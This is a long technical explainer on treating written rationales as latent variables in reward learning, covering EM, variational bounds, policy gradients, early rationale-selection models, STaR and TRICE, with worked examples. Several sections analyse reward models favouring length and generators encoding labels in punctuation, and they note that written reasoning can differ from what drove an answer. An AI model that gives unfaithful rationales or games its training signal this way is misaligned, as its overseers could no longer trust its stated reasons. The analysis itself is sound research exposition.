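# Reasoning as a latent variable in reward learning: EM, variational and reinforcement learning approaches, and what happens to the rationales

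## Rationales as unobserved variables: definitions and a worked example

Reward learning trains an AI system on judgments of outputs rather than on a hand-written objective. In its most common form, a rater reads a question and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. If the rater picks A, the dataset records the question, both responses and the label "A preferred", but not the rater's reason. The label would be the same whether A was correct and B was wrong, or A was just longer and looked more thorough.

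Many language models now write something like a reason before the answer or verdict, such as a page of working on a math problem or a short critique of two responses. This text is the rationale, also called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Since the training data contain labels but no rationales, the rationale is what statisticians call a latent variable, a quantity that is in the probability model but not in the data. Treating the rationale as a latent variable means training the model so that the recorded label is likely on average over all the rationales the model might write. This approach is attractive largely because nobody has to supply a correct rationale. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* that rationales are expensive to produce by hand, while datasets of questions with correct answers are easy to find.

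"Latent reasoning" can also mean multi-step computation in a model's hidden vectors, with no text. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) defines the term this way, and *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) present models that reason this way. The two meanings are easy to confuse, especially since *ReGuLaR* uses one of the bounds derived below for training. A rationale, however, is text, and it is latent only because the training data doesn't include it.

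The latent-variable view covers two kinds of training. The first is learning a reward model from preferences. A reward model scores responses, and developers use its scores to train another language model, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. InstructGPT, the OpenAI recipe from around the time of ChatGPT's release, trained its reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts and then optimized the language model against it on about 31,000. The language model learns to produce whatever raises the reward model's score, so a bad reason behind those scores affects the language model too. The second kind is learning to reason from rewards or reference answers. The dataset contains a problem and its answer, or a program checks the answer and returns a reward, but the reasoning between problem and answer is missing.

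The input is x, the label is y and the rationale is z. In reward modeling, x is the question and both responses, and y is the rater's choice. In a math dataset, x is the problem and y is the reference answer. The scheme also applies more generally. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a story that opens with a hungry cat (x) and ends with a sleepy one (y), where z is the missing sentence in which the cat eats a mouse.

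### From a recorded choice to a probability

To train on preferences, a developer needs a rule that turns scores into the probability of a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a positive strength, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

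The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 0.41 gives 0.6, a lead of 2.94 gives 0.95, and adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to raise the log probability of the raters' choices, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that nobody should read a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

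Besides the rater's reasons, a preference label often omits how strongly the rater preferred the response. Raters often record this strength, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, the most common practice is to discard it and keep only which response won. Llama 2's developers included the strength in the loss as a margin, but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing the benefit shrink at larger scale.

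A standard scalar reward model reads a question and a response and directly outputs a number. A model that uses rationales first writes a rationale z, then uses it to score the responses. The probability of the rater's choice therefore becomes p(y|x,z), the probability of the label y given the input x and the rationale z. For a math problem, p(y|x,z) is the probability of producing the reference answer after the working z. Phan and colleagues set this probability to 0 or 1, because they take good working to leave no doubt about the answer. With preferences, however, a sensible remark about two essays can leave the choice between them open.

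### Three rationales for one label

Suppose that for the pair above, where the rater chose A, the model could write only three rationales: "A is correct", "A is longer" and "B is more polite". Without access to the label, it writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which form the prior over rationales, p(z|x). The model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.6 after "A is correct", 0.95 after "A is longer" and 0.2 after "B is more polite". In Bradley–Terry terms, A leads B by 0.41 points after the first rationale and by 2.94 after the second, and trails by 1.39 after the third.

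The marginal likelihood is the probability of the label once the choice of rationale has been averaged out:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z), summing over every rationale z

Here it is 0.30 + 0.19 + 0.06 = 0.55, so if the model writes a rationale as it normally would and then chooses, it agrees with the rater 55% of the time.

The posterior over rationales runs the other way. It takes the label as given and asks which rationales could have led to it:

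p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / p(y|x)

| Rationale | Prior | Probability of the label | Product | Posterior | Posterior ÷ prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is correct | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.545 | 1.09 |
| A is longer | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.345 | 1.73 |
| B is more polite | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.109 | 0.36 |

"A is correct" still has the largest posterior because its prior was so much larger than the others. But "A is longer" gains by far the most, going from a fifth of the probability to more than a third, even though it is a bad reason to prefer a response. The last column of the table is p(y|x,z) divided by 0.55, so a rationale's probability rises or falls only according to how well it predicts the label. The formula doesn't take into account whether the rationale is a good reason or whether A really is correct.

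The 0.95 in this example is invented, but in a trained model the probability after "A is longer" can stay that high only if raters across the dataset do tend to choose the longer response. That makes the problem worse, because a model that exploits length would then be predicting raters accurately. The textbook reprints a well-known prompt for using language models as judges, which explicitly instructs the model not to let the length of the responses influence its evaluation. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) names overfitting to superficial patterns as a standing weakness of reward models that write no rationale. Adding a rationale does not remove the pattern from the data, and may only put it into words.

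The posterior describes which of the model's rationales fit the label, under the model's own probabilities. It doesn't show why the rater chose that label, since the rater may have had a fourth reason that the model never generates.

### Expectation-maximization

Training should raise the log of the marginal likelihood. (All logarithms here are natural ones, and log 0.55 = −0.598.) Differentiating it gives a result that nearly every method relies on:

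∇ log p(y|x) = average of ∇ log [p(z|x) p(y|x,z)], with z drawn from the posterior

The trainer can therefore make the label more likely by raising the probability of the rationales that the posterior favors and the probability of the label given those rationales. Expectation-maximization (EM) does this by alternating between an E-step, in which the trainer samples rationales from the posterior, and an M-step, in which the trainer fine-tunes the model on them as if they had been in the dataset.

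With three rationales whose effect on the label is held fixed, the M-step sets the new prior equal to the old posterior. After one round, the model writes "A is correct" with probability 0.545 and "A is longer" with probability 0.345, and the marginal likelihood rises from 0.55 to 0.677. After a second round, the marginal likelihood is 0.757, and "A is longer" is slightly more probable than "A is correct", at 0.485 to 0.483. With further rounds, the marginal likelihood, which is the objective being maximized, keeps increasing towards 0.95 as the model comes to write "A is longer" every time.

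Real training is less extreme, since one set of parameters serves thousands of examples and length will mislead on some of them. The larger obstacle is the E-step. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible 100-token rationales is 470 digits long. That is too many to sum over to get the marginal likelihood, which is the denominator of the posterior. Hu and colleagues point out that the product of a finished rationale's prior and the label's probability is easy to compute, but that it is hard to sample a rationale from the posterior one token at a time, because choosing each token requires knowing where the text has to end up.

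### Lower bounds on the marginal likelihood

A way round the sum is to maximize something computable that is never larger than log p(y|x). Take any distribution q over rationales, perhaps from a second model that has access to the label. Multiply and divide by q inside the sum, and the marginal likelihood becomes an average over samples from q. The logarithm is a concave function, so the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), and therefore

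log p(y|x) ≥ average over q of log [p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / q(z)]

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Rearranging it shows what it rewards:

ELBO = average over q of log p(y|x,z) − KL(q ‖ prior)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The ELBO is therefore higher when q favors rationales that predict the label, and lower when q favors rationales that the model would seldom write on its own. If q puts 0.5 on "A is correct", 0.4 on "A is longer" and 0.1 on "B is more polite", the ELBO is −0.604, slightly below the true log-probability of the label, −0.598. The gap always equals KL(q ‖ posterior), so the bound is exact when q is the posterior.

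The value of a KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ posterior), averages over rationales sampled from q, while forward KL, KL(posterior ‖ q), averages over rationales sampled from the posterior. Suppose q always produces "A is longer". The reverse KL is 1.06, which is high but finite because that rationale is plausible given the label. The forward KL is infinite, because "A is correct" has a posterior probability of 0.545 and q never produces it. Fitting q by reverse KL can therefore yield a sampler that repeats a single rationale, while forward KL forces q to cover every rationale with substantial posterior probability. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) switches from reverse to forward KL to train q, partly because q might otherwise learn the shortcut of copying the answer into the rationale.

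A trained q has a cost, namely a second large model to train and run. Lee and colleagues, who treat the rationales of a scalar reward model as latent, add an objection of principle: a model that writes rationales with the label in view may learn to produce a spurious justification for any label at all. They avoid both problems by setting q equal to the prior. So do Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, for math problems and proofs. The KL term in the ELBO disappears, and what remains is the Jensen bound:

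log p(y|x) ≥ average over the prior of log p(y|x,z)

Let the model write its rationales without the label, and average the log-probability that the label gets after each. In the example this is 0.5 × log 0.6 + 0.2 × log 0.95 + 0.3 × log 0.2 = −0.749. The gap to the true value is 0.151, and by the rule above it equals the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior. (In the opposite order the divergence is 0.126.)

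Tang and colleagues note that the gap closes if every rationale the model might write gives the label the same probability. If all three sentences had led to 0.55, the bound would have been exact. The gap therefore measures how much the verdict depends on which rationale the model happens to write. The Jensen bound also heavily penalizes rationales that make the label unlikely. "B is more polite" has 30% of the prior but accounts for nearly two thirds of the −0.749, because the logarithm falls steeply as a probability nears zero.

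That harshness is what the importance-weighted bound relaxes. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, introduced it for image models, arguing that the ordinary ELBO is too strict on a sampler that finds good explanations only some of the time; one that hits the right region with 20% of its samples might be quite good enough. The remedy is to draw K rationales, average their weights, and take the logarithm afterward:

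log p(y|x) ≥ average of log [(w1 + … + wK) / K], where w = p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / q(z)

If q is the prior, each weight is p(y|x,z). Suppose the two samples are "A is correct" and "B is more polite". Scored separately, their logs average −1.060. Scored together, their mean probability is 0.4, and its log is −0.916, which is higher because averaging before taking the log reduces the effect of the low-probability sample. Over all possible pairs, the two-sample bound is −0.667, compared with −0.749 for single samples, and the three-sample bound is −0.641. Burda and colleagues proved that adding a sample never loosens the bound and that the bound converges to the true log marginal likelihood if the weights are bounded. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) offers the intuition that an average of several weights is near zero less often than a single weight is, and values near zero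 pull the logarithm down. Increasing K, the number of samples, requires more sampling per example. Tang and colleagues also report that updates become noisier as K grows, because all K samples share one logarithm.

### The policy gradient

The same quantities turn up in reinforcement learning, where people call the model a policy and its sampled text an action. The policy gradient is the update

(reward − baseline) × ∇ log p(z|x), averaged over rationales that the model samples

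The update makes a rationale more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. The baseline is usually an average of the rewards for the same input. If it does not depend on the rationale being scored, subtracting it reduces noise without changing the expected update.

Differentiating the Jensen bound gives this same update with log p(y|x,z) as the reward, so no separate reward function is needed. It also gives a second term, ∇ log p(y|x,z), which is ordinary supervised training on the label with the sampled rationale as context. In the example, the three rewards are −0.511, −0.051 and −1.609, and the baseline is their average, −0.749. Subtracting the baseline leaves +0.24 for "A is correct", +0.70 for "A is longer" and −0.86 for "B is more polite".

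Reinforcement learning on checked answers typically gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward after a given rationale is then p(y|x,z), and the overall expected reward is the marginal likelihood, without the logarithm. The differences from the baseline become +0.05, +0.40 and −0.35. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this standard objective as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood, because the leading term of the series log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − … is the expected reward minus a constant. For a single example, the gradients of the two objectives point in the same direction, and the gradient of the log is the gradient of the expected reward divided by the marginal likelihood, 0.55. Zhou and colleagues show that, across a dataset, leaving out this division biases training toward questions the model already gets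 right.

The objectives above differ in how strongly they favor the bad reason, but they all rank the three sentences in the same order, with "A is longer" first. Under the 0–1 reward, "A is longer" gets a push eight times as strong as "A is correct". Under the Jensen bound, the push is only about three times as strong, because the logarithm increases only a little from 0.6 to 0.95 but a great deal as the value rises from 0.2.

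### Faithful, calibrated, instrumental

A rationale is instrumental if it raises the probability of the right label. All the formulas measure this property, and the rationale "A is longer" has it. Faithfulness, human readability and calibration are separate matters.

A rationale is faithful if it describes the considerations that determined the output, even if those considerations are bad. If the score depends on length, "A is longer" is a faithful rationale, and it helps a reader spot the flaw in the reward model. It is worse if the model writes "A is correct" and then scores by length anyway. The probabilities in the table cannot distinguish these two cases, because they show how the score changes with the sentence, not whether the sentence describes the cause. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) cites evidence from Turpin and colleagues (2023) that the reasoning a model writes out can differ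 from the reasoning that produced its answer.

Readability has slightly more protection. With a fixed prior, the KL term in the ELBO penalizes q for producing text that is improbable under the original model, which keeps the rationales close to normal prose. The Jensen bound has no such penalty, because q is the prior and both change together during training. A string of odd symbols that raised the label's probability to 0.95 would score as well as a sentence that did the same. Legibility then depends on the model starting out writing prose, and on any separate penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the original model. The textbook reports that such penalties have become less common in training on checked answers, and that many implementations switch them off.

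Calibration has two meanings, and a model can easily be calibrated in one sense but not the other. The first concerns the final probability. A reward model is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives A a probability of 0.55, raters choose A 55% of the time. Likelihood training encourages this because it uses the logarithm of the probability as the reward. Suppose raters choose A in 70% of similar cases and the model gives A a probability p. Its average log score, 0.7 × log p + 0.3 × log(1 − p), is highest at p = 0.7. If the reward were the probability itself, the average would be 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which keeps rising until p = 1, so the model would do best by claiming certainty. The incentive applies only to the training data, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* lists calibration, along with accuracy on held-out pairs, among the things a developer has to check.

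The 0.55 is an average over rationales, but a system that samples only one rationale will give 0.6, 0.95 or 0.2 as its final number. Those individual values can be badly calibrated even if their average is not. Estimating the average requires sampling several rationales for the same input and combining the results. Phan and colleagues interpret self-consistency, which samples many solutions to a problem and keeps the most frequent answer, as an estimate of this marginal distribution.

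The second meaning concerns confidence that the model states in words. If a rationale ends with "I am 90% sure that A is better", every formula above treats those words as part of z. The formulas don't penalize the mismatch if the score that follows gives A a probability of 0.6, or reward the closeness if it gives 0.95. A model can therefore be well calibrated in its final probability but very overconfident in its prose. Likelihood training will not correct the prose, because no term in it compares the stated 90% with how often the rater chooses A. Written grades have a related defect, which Lee and colleagues raise against reward models that state their scores in text. A model that writes 8.0 for A and 6.5 for B has ranked the two, but there is no rule for turning the 1.5-point difference into a probability, as there is with Bradley–Terry scores.

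## Early models that select words of the input as rationales

Before language models wrote out their reasoning, researchers built simpler systems that marked some of the words in the input and made a prediction from those words alone. Each rationale was a list of yes-or-no choices, one per word. These systems were small and their results are now outdated, but their training objective belongs to the same family as current ones. By 2019, researchers had found a serious flaw in that objective.

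Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed the design that most of this work follows. One network, the generator, reads the whole text x and gives each word a probability of selection. Sampling from those probabilities produces a selection z. A second network, the predictor, receives the selected words and nothing else, and outputs an estimate of the label y. The training data contain no marked words, and Lei and colleagues accordingly call the rationale a latent variable. (LatentRM, a recent reward model, has the same two-part structure.)

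### Training on the label alone

Each selection has a cost:

cost(z) = (prediction − y)² + λ1 × (number of selected words) + λ2 × (number of switches)

A switch is a point where the text passes from unselected to selected words or back. The squared error is small when the selected words suffice for the prediction. Without the λ1 penalty, the generator could select every word. The λ2 penalty favors phrases over scattered words.

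Training minimizes the average cost over the selections that the generator samples. Apart from constants, squared error is the negative log-probability of the label under a normal distribution of fixed width, so this amounts to maximizing the Jensen bound minus the two penalties. As with written rationales, there are too many selections to sum over, so the trainer samples a few and estimates the generator's gradient as

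average of cost(z) × ∇ log p(z|x)

This is the policy gradient with the negative cost as the reward and no baseline. The predictor gets ordinary supervised training on whichever words the generator sampled.

The experiment used BeerAdvocate, a site where people review beers in prose and rate aspects such as appearance, smell and palate out of five stars. Ratings of different aspects have an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model could predict the appearance rating quite well from praise of the smell. Nothing in the cost forbids that. Lei and colleagues dealt with it in the data instead, picking out 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings were less correlated. They then tested the rationales on 994 reviews in which annotators had labeled each sentence with the aspect it discusses. Precision is the percentage of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect:

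| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Neural network with attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator and predictor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All three methods selected 13–14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other aspects. The generator found the right sentences without any annotated examples. But the annotations only record what each sentence is about, so every word of a sentence about appearance counts as correct, including "a" and "the". A precision of 96.3% therefore doesn't establish that the selected words are the reason for the rating.

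### A code that predicts perfectly

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) described a failure they call degeneration, in which the model satisfies this objective with rationales that explain nothing. For example, the generator selects a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one, and the predictor learns which mark goes with which label. Selecting the first word for one class and the last word for the other works just as well.

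The likelihood can't exclude a code of this kind. Suppose a positive review (y = 1) contains "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", the example rationale that Lei and colleagues give. The generator reads the whole review, so it can infer the label before it selects anything. If it then selects only a full stop, and the predictor has learned that a lone full stop means a positive review, the prediction is 1 and the squared error is 0. Selecting the six-word phrase can't give a lower error, so the choice depends on the penalties. With λ1 = 0.0003 and λ2 = 0.0006, which are among the values in the beer experiment, the penalty for the phrase is 6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0030. The penalty for a full stop in mid-review is 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015, so the full stop has the lower total loss.

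Switching to another objective of the same family doesn't help. Under a perfect code, p(y|x,z) is 1 for the generator's selection. The marginal likelihood is then 1, and the log-likelihood and its lower bounds are 0, the highest possible value. The posterior over rationales equals the prior, so EM doesn't change the generator, and the policy gradient has no differences in reward to act on.

Training can produce the code from a chance imbalance, without anyone designing it. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and the generator selects a full stop in 55% of the positive reviews and 45% of the negative ones, and a comma in the rest. A predictor trained on these selections learns to give "positive" a probability of 0.55 after a full stop and 0.45 after a comma. In a positive review, selecting the full stop now gives the generator a reward of log 0.55 = −0.60, while selecting the comma gives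 log 0.45 = −0.80. The next update therefore makes the generator more likely to select the full stop in positive reviews and, by the same reasoning, the comma in negative ones. As the imbalance grows, the predictor becomes more confident in it.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace the failure to this dependence on the generator. This particular generator's choice of a full stop may reveal a lot about a beer, even though the full stop itself carries no information about it. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines this as label leakage, which occurs when knowing that the selector made the selection changes the label's probability, even after the selected values are taken into account.

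In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give a general proof that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution under any penalty that grows with the size of the selection selects at most one feature. They also trained an existing system, L2X, to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and it classified the digits with 96% accuracy. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit, but the selector can determine the digit first and encode it in the pixel's position.

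The evidence from beer reviews is weaker. On a version of the task with two labels, Yu and colleagues found that the 2016 design tended to select color words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Since most descriptions of appearance begin with the color, they suspected that the generator had sorted colors into a positive set and a negative set. The design's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full text. But color may also be real evidence of the rating, if reviewers tend to like dark beers. Yu and colleagues add that star ratings on a continuous scale give the generator finer feedback and make such codes for the label less likely, which may help explain why the original results looked so good.

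### A second predictor on the unselected words

Their repair is a complement predictor, a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out of the selection. The generator pays an additional penalty:

max(0, predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h)

The penalty disappears only if the complement predictor's loss exceeds the main predictor's by at least the margin h. Under the punctuation code, the phrase about the ruby color stays among the unselected words, so both losses are close to 0 and the penalty is about h. If the generator selects the phrase and no other clue remains, the complement predictor can only guess between two equally common labels. Its loss is log 2, or about 0.69, and the penalty disappears for any h up to that value.

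Yu and colleagues also tested a label-aware generator, which receives a prediction of the label made from the full text. This makes a code very easy to learn. With 10% of the words selected, the results on reviews covering several aspects were:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.05 | 86.14 |
| 2016 design with complement predictor | 83.45 | 86.54 |
| Label-aware generator | 87.10 | 68.37 |
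| Label-aware generator with complement predictor | 86.16 | 85.67 |

Without the complement predictor, the label-aware generator almost matches the 87.59% accuracy of a model that reads the whole input, but the precision of its rationales falls by 18 points. Choosing among these models by accuracy would therefore select the one with the worst rationales. Adding the complement predictor recovers nearly all of the lost precision and lowers accuracy by about one point.

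The model did less well on a harder version of the task that kept only the sentences about appearance. It lowered the accuracy of predictions made using only the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6%. That is still far above chance, so plenty of evidence remained outside the selection. When two evaluators read the reviews with the rationales masked, they said in 54.0% of cases that they couldn't tell the sentiment, compared with 43.5% for the 2016 design.

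Yu and colleagues proved that a selection is a global optimum of their objective if it is short, suffices for the prediction, and leaves the remaining words less informative by the margin. The proof assumes sufficiently powerful predictors, and training may not find the optimum. Better training also wouldn't ensure that the predictor uses the informative words in the selection. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, point out that a generator can select all the informative words and add a cue, such as the first word of the text for one class and the first two words for the other. The predictor can then use only the cue. The complement predictor fails, as intended, and the selection looks sensible, but the informative words have no effect on the prediction.

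Zheng and colleagues also checked how stable the selections are by replacing single words in movie-review sentences with words of similar meaning. Among the cases where the model's prediction stayed the same, the selection changed in about 23% for the 2016 design and about 34% for a variant with smooth selection variables, the approach of *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019). Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences and got 45 of 80 right, which is about chance.

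### What a reader takes a highlight to mean

Researchers had called these models faithful because the predictor provably receives only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, accept this but argue that it isn't enough, because readers also make assumptions about why the model highlighted those words. A reader may take them for a summary, chosen before the decision and containing what it needs, or for evidence, chosen after the decision to support it. The words should be a summary, since the generator selects them before the predictor decides. But the generator can also predict the answer itself and then select whatever words will lead the predictor to the same answer, in which case neither assumption is safe.

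In an example invented by Jacovi and Goldberg, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The generator treats the review as negative because of the word "Iran", which happens to correlate with negative reviews in its training data, and passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. This highlight looks reasonable but hides the real cause, so Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility to human readers as a test. The example also shows that the architecture guarantees faithfulness only to the predictor, which had no other input, and not to the system as a whole.

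Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether a separate classifier could predict the model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. For the 2016 design, it was right 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% of the time on news topics, where chance is 25%. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the positions. A model that selects words only for their meaning could produce some of the same pattern if, say, unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end.

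In their alternative, the predictor first decides from the full text, and a selector then looks for words from which the same predictor reaches the same decision. The highlight can't have caused the decision, so a reader can safely treat it as evidence, though not as a complete list of what mattered. Zheng and colleagues object that a sentence with most of its words masked is unlike normal text, and that a model's output on it may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg had included randomly masked texts in the predictor's training, which should reduce the problem.

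### Later repairs

Later researchers mostly tried to prevent the predictor from learning a code. Jethani and colleagues train the predictor beforehand on randomly chosen subsets of the input. A random choice encodes nothing, so the predictor has no code to learn. But the predictor must then handle any subset, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the input.

Liu and colleagues keep the joint training and add an attacker, a network that searches for selections that the predictor will misclassify, such as a full stop from a negative review. They then train the predictor to rate such selections as equally likely to be positive or negative. On beer appearance, with 10% of the words selected, agreement with human annotation rose from 48.8 to 57.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall. They also report that a predictor trained on a random tenth of each review reached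 about 95% accuracy on its training data, while one trained on full texts reached 58% on the same fragments. The 95% did not carry over to new reviews, so it may reflect memorization more than a code. The attacker's high success rate against the design without this extra training is better evidence of a code.

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) found the same failure in numerical data. In their test, the sign of one variable decides which of two formulas produces the label, so that variable always matters. INVASE, a jointly trained system that sets unselected variables to zero, marked it as important only about 51% of the time, because the zero had come to stand for one of the two signs. Ellinson and colleagues proved that the usual loss function allows a system to omit this variable at least 50% of the time without predicting less accurately. Replacing unselected variables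 with random draws from each variable's distribution, instead of zeros, brought the median detection rate to 100%. Language models that write their reasoning freely have no unselected variables to replace, so this remedy doesn't transfer directly to them.

The older ideas remain in use. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) uses decisions of the European Court of Human Rights to evaluate a method built on Yu and colleagues' three conditions, and finds that legal experts disagree with the rationales it extracts. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) train generator–predictor pairs built from modern language and vision networks, and still say the design guarantees faithfulness. They replace unselected features with zeros, the same kind of fixed filler that had become a signal in INVASE.

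## STaR and TRICE: alternating between sampling rationales and fine-tuning

Once language models could write out their reasoning, a single model could serve as both generator and predictor. This also made the E-step of EM simple in the common case where an answer is either right or wrong. There, p(y|x,z) is 1 or 0, and the posterior is the prior restricted to rationales that end in the right answer. A trainer can sample from it by rejection sampling, which means having the model attempt the question repeatedly and discarding the attempts with wrong answers. This is slow when the model is seldom right and produces nothing when the model is never right, so the methods below differ mainly in how they handle hard questions.

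### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a handful of worked examples as a prompt. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. If the answer is right, the trainer keeps the rationale.
3. If it is wrong, the trainer adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint and asks for a new rationale. If this attempt ends in the right answer, the trainer keeps it but deletes the hint, as though the model had found the answer unaided.
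4. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on everything kept, and the result starts the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR raised this to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. Without the hints, it reached 68.8%. The hints mattered most in arithmetic, where one round with them raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they added only 0.6 points, bringing accuracy to 10.7%. Later methods still use the same loop, though these scores are now only of historical interest.

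STaR departs from exact EM in several ways. It uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so each question gets one fixed rationale instead of a sample from the posterior. Zelikman and colleagues chose greedy decoding because more random sampling produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic it turned the model's working into nonsense. STaR also trains for many steps on the same rationales while the model changes, and it restarts from the original model each round to limit overfitting.

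The hinted rationales are a further departure. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* that rationales a model writes with the answer in its prompt do not follow the posterior. A trainer could correct for this by weighting each rationale by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint, but STaR weights them all equally.

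Finally, STaR gives little weight to hard questions. Zelikman and colleagues derive it as an approximate policy gradient on the expected number of right answers. As the first section explained, this gradient weights each question by p(y|x), so a question that the model gets right 2% of the time has 1/45 of the weight of one that it gets right 90% of the time. Questions that it gets wrong even with the hint have no weight.

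### TRICE

Phan and colleagues designed TRICE to maximize the log marginal likelihood itself, averaged over the training questions. With p(y|x,z) fixed at 0 or 1, the gradient from the first section reduces to the average of ∇ log p(z|x) over rationales drawn from the posterior.

TRICE stores one rationale for each question. Whenever a question comes up in training, the model writes a new rationale, which replaces the stored one if it leads to the right answer. The update then makes the stored rationale more likely. TRICE skips the question if it has not yet found a rationale that leads to the right answer.

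The successive stored rationales form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. The replacement rule is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which accepts a proposal z′ in place of z with probability

min(1, p(y|x,z′) / p(y|x,z))

This rule leaves the posterior unchanged, so repeated steps bring the stored rationale closer to a true posterior sample. When answers are either right or wrong, the rule reduces to accepting every proposed rationale that leads to the right answer. Phan and colleagues also describe the general version, which would suit preferences. In the three-rationale example from the first section, the chain would accept a move from "A is longer" to "A is correct" with probability 0.6/0.95 = 0.63, and would always accept the reverse move. In the long run, it would hold "A is longer" 34.5% of the time, which is that rationale's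 posterior probability.

The average number of attempts between replacements is 1/p(y|x), so a question that the model gets right 2% of the time keeps the same rationale for about 50 attempts. Unlike in STaR, the question stays in the training set, but the model trains on an outdated rationale until a new one replaces it.

The update described so far ignores failed attempts. TRICE uses them through a control variate, a quantity that averages zero and cancels some of the noise in an estimate. It subtracts β × ∇ log p(z′|x) from each update, where z′ is the new attempt and β is roughly the model's current success rate, estimated from the other questions in the batch. A right attempt therefore gets a weight of 1 − β, while a wrong one gets −β and the stored rationale gets 1. At a success rate of 90%, a right attempt gets only 0.1 and a wrong one gets −0.9. As the success rate approaches 100%,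 the variance of the update shrinks to zero. When the success rate is low, β is near zero and failures hardly count, because one of very many wrong rationales gives little information about what a right one looks like.

The weights 1 − β and −β are the same as in a policy gradient with a 0–1 reward and a baseline of β. TRICE adds only the stored rationale, which it uses when a newly sampled one leads to a wrong answer. This restores the weight that STaR takes away from hard questions, provided the stored rationale is close to a posterior sample.

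Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, and tuned only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input. They used GSM8K and the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, most of which had just 150 training questions. Accuracy with greedy decoding was as follows:

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no rationales | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
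| Rejection sampling, four attempts per question | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE with control variate | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE beat STaR by 11 points on one benchmark and 21 on the other. STaR never found a rationale that led to the correct answer for about 8% of the BIG-Bench Hard training questions and 20% of those in GSM8K, compared with about 1% for TRICE. STaR had also memorized its rationales almost word for word on 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so it was likely to produce the same ones in the next round. The small training sets may have put STaR at a disadvantage.

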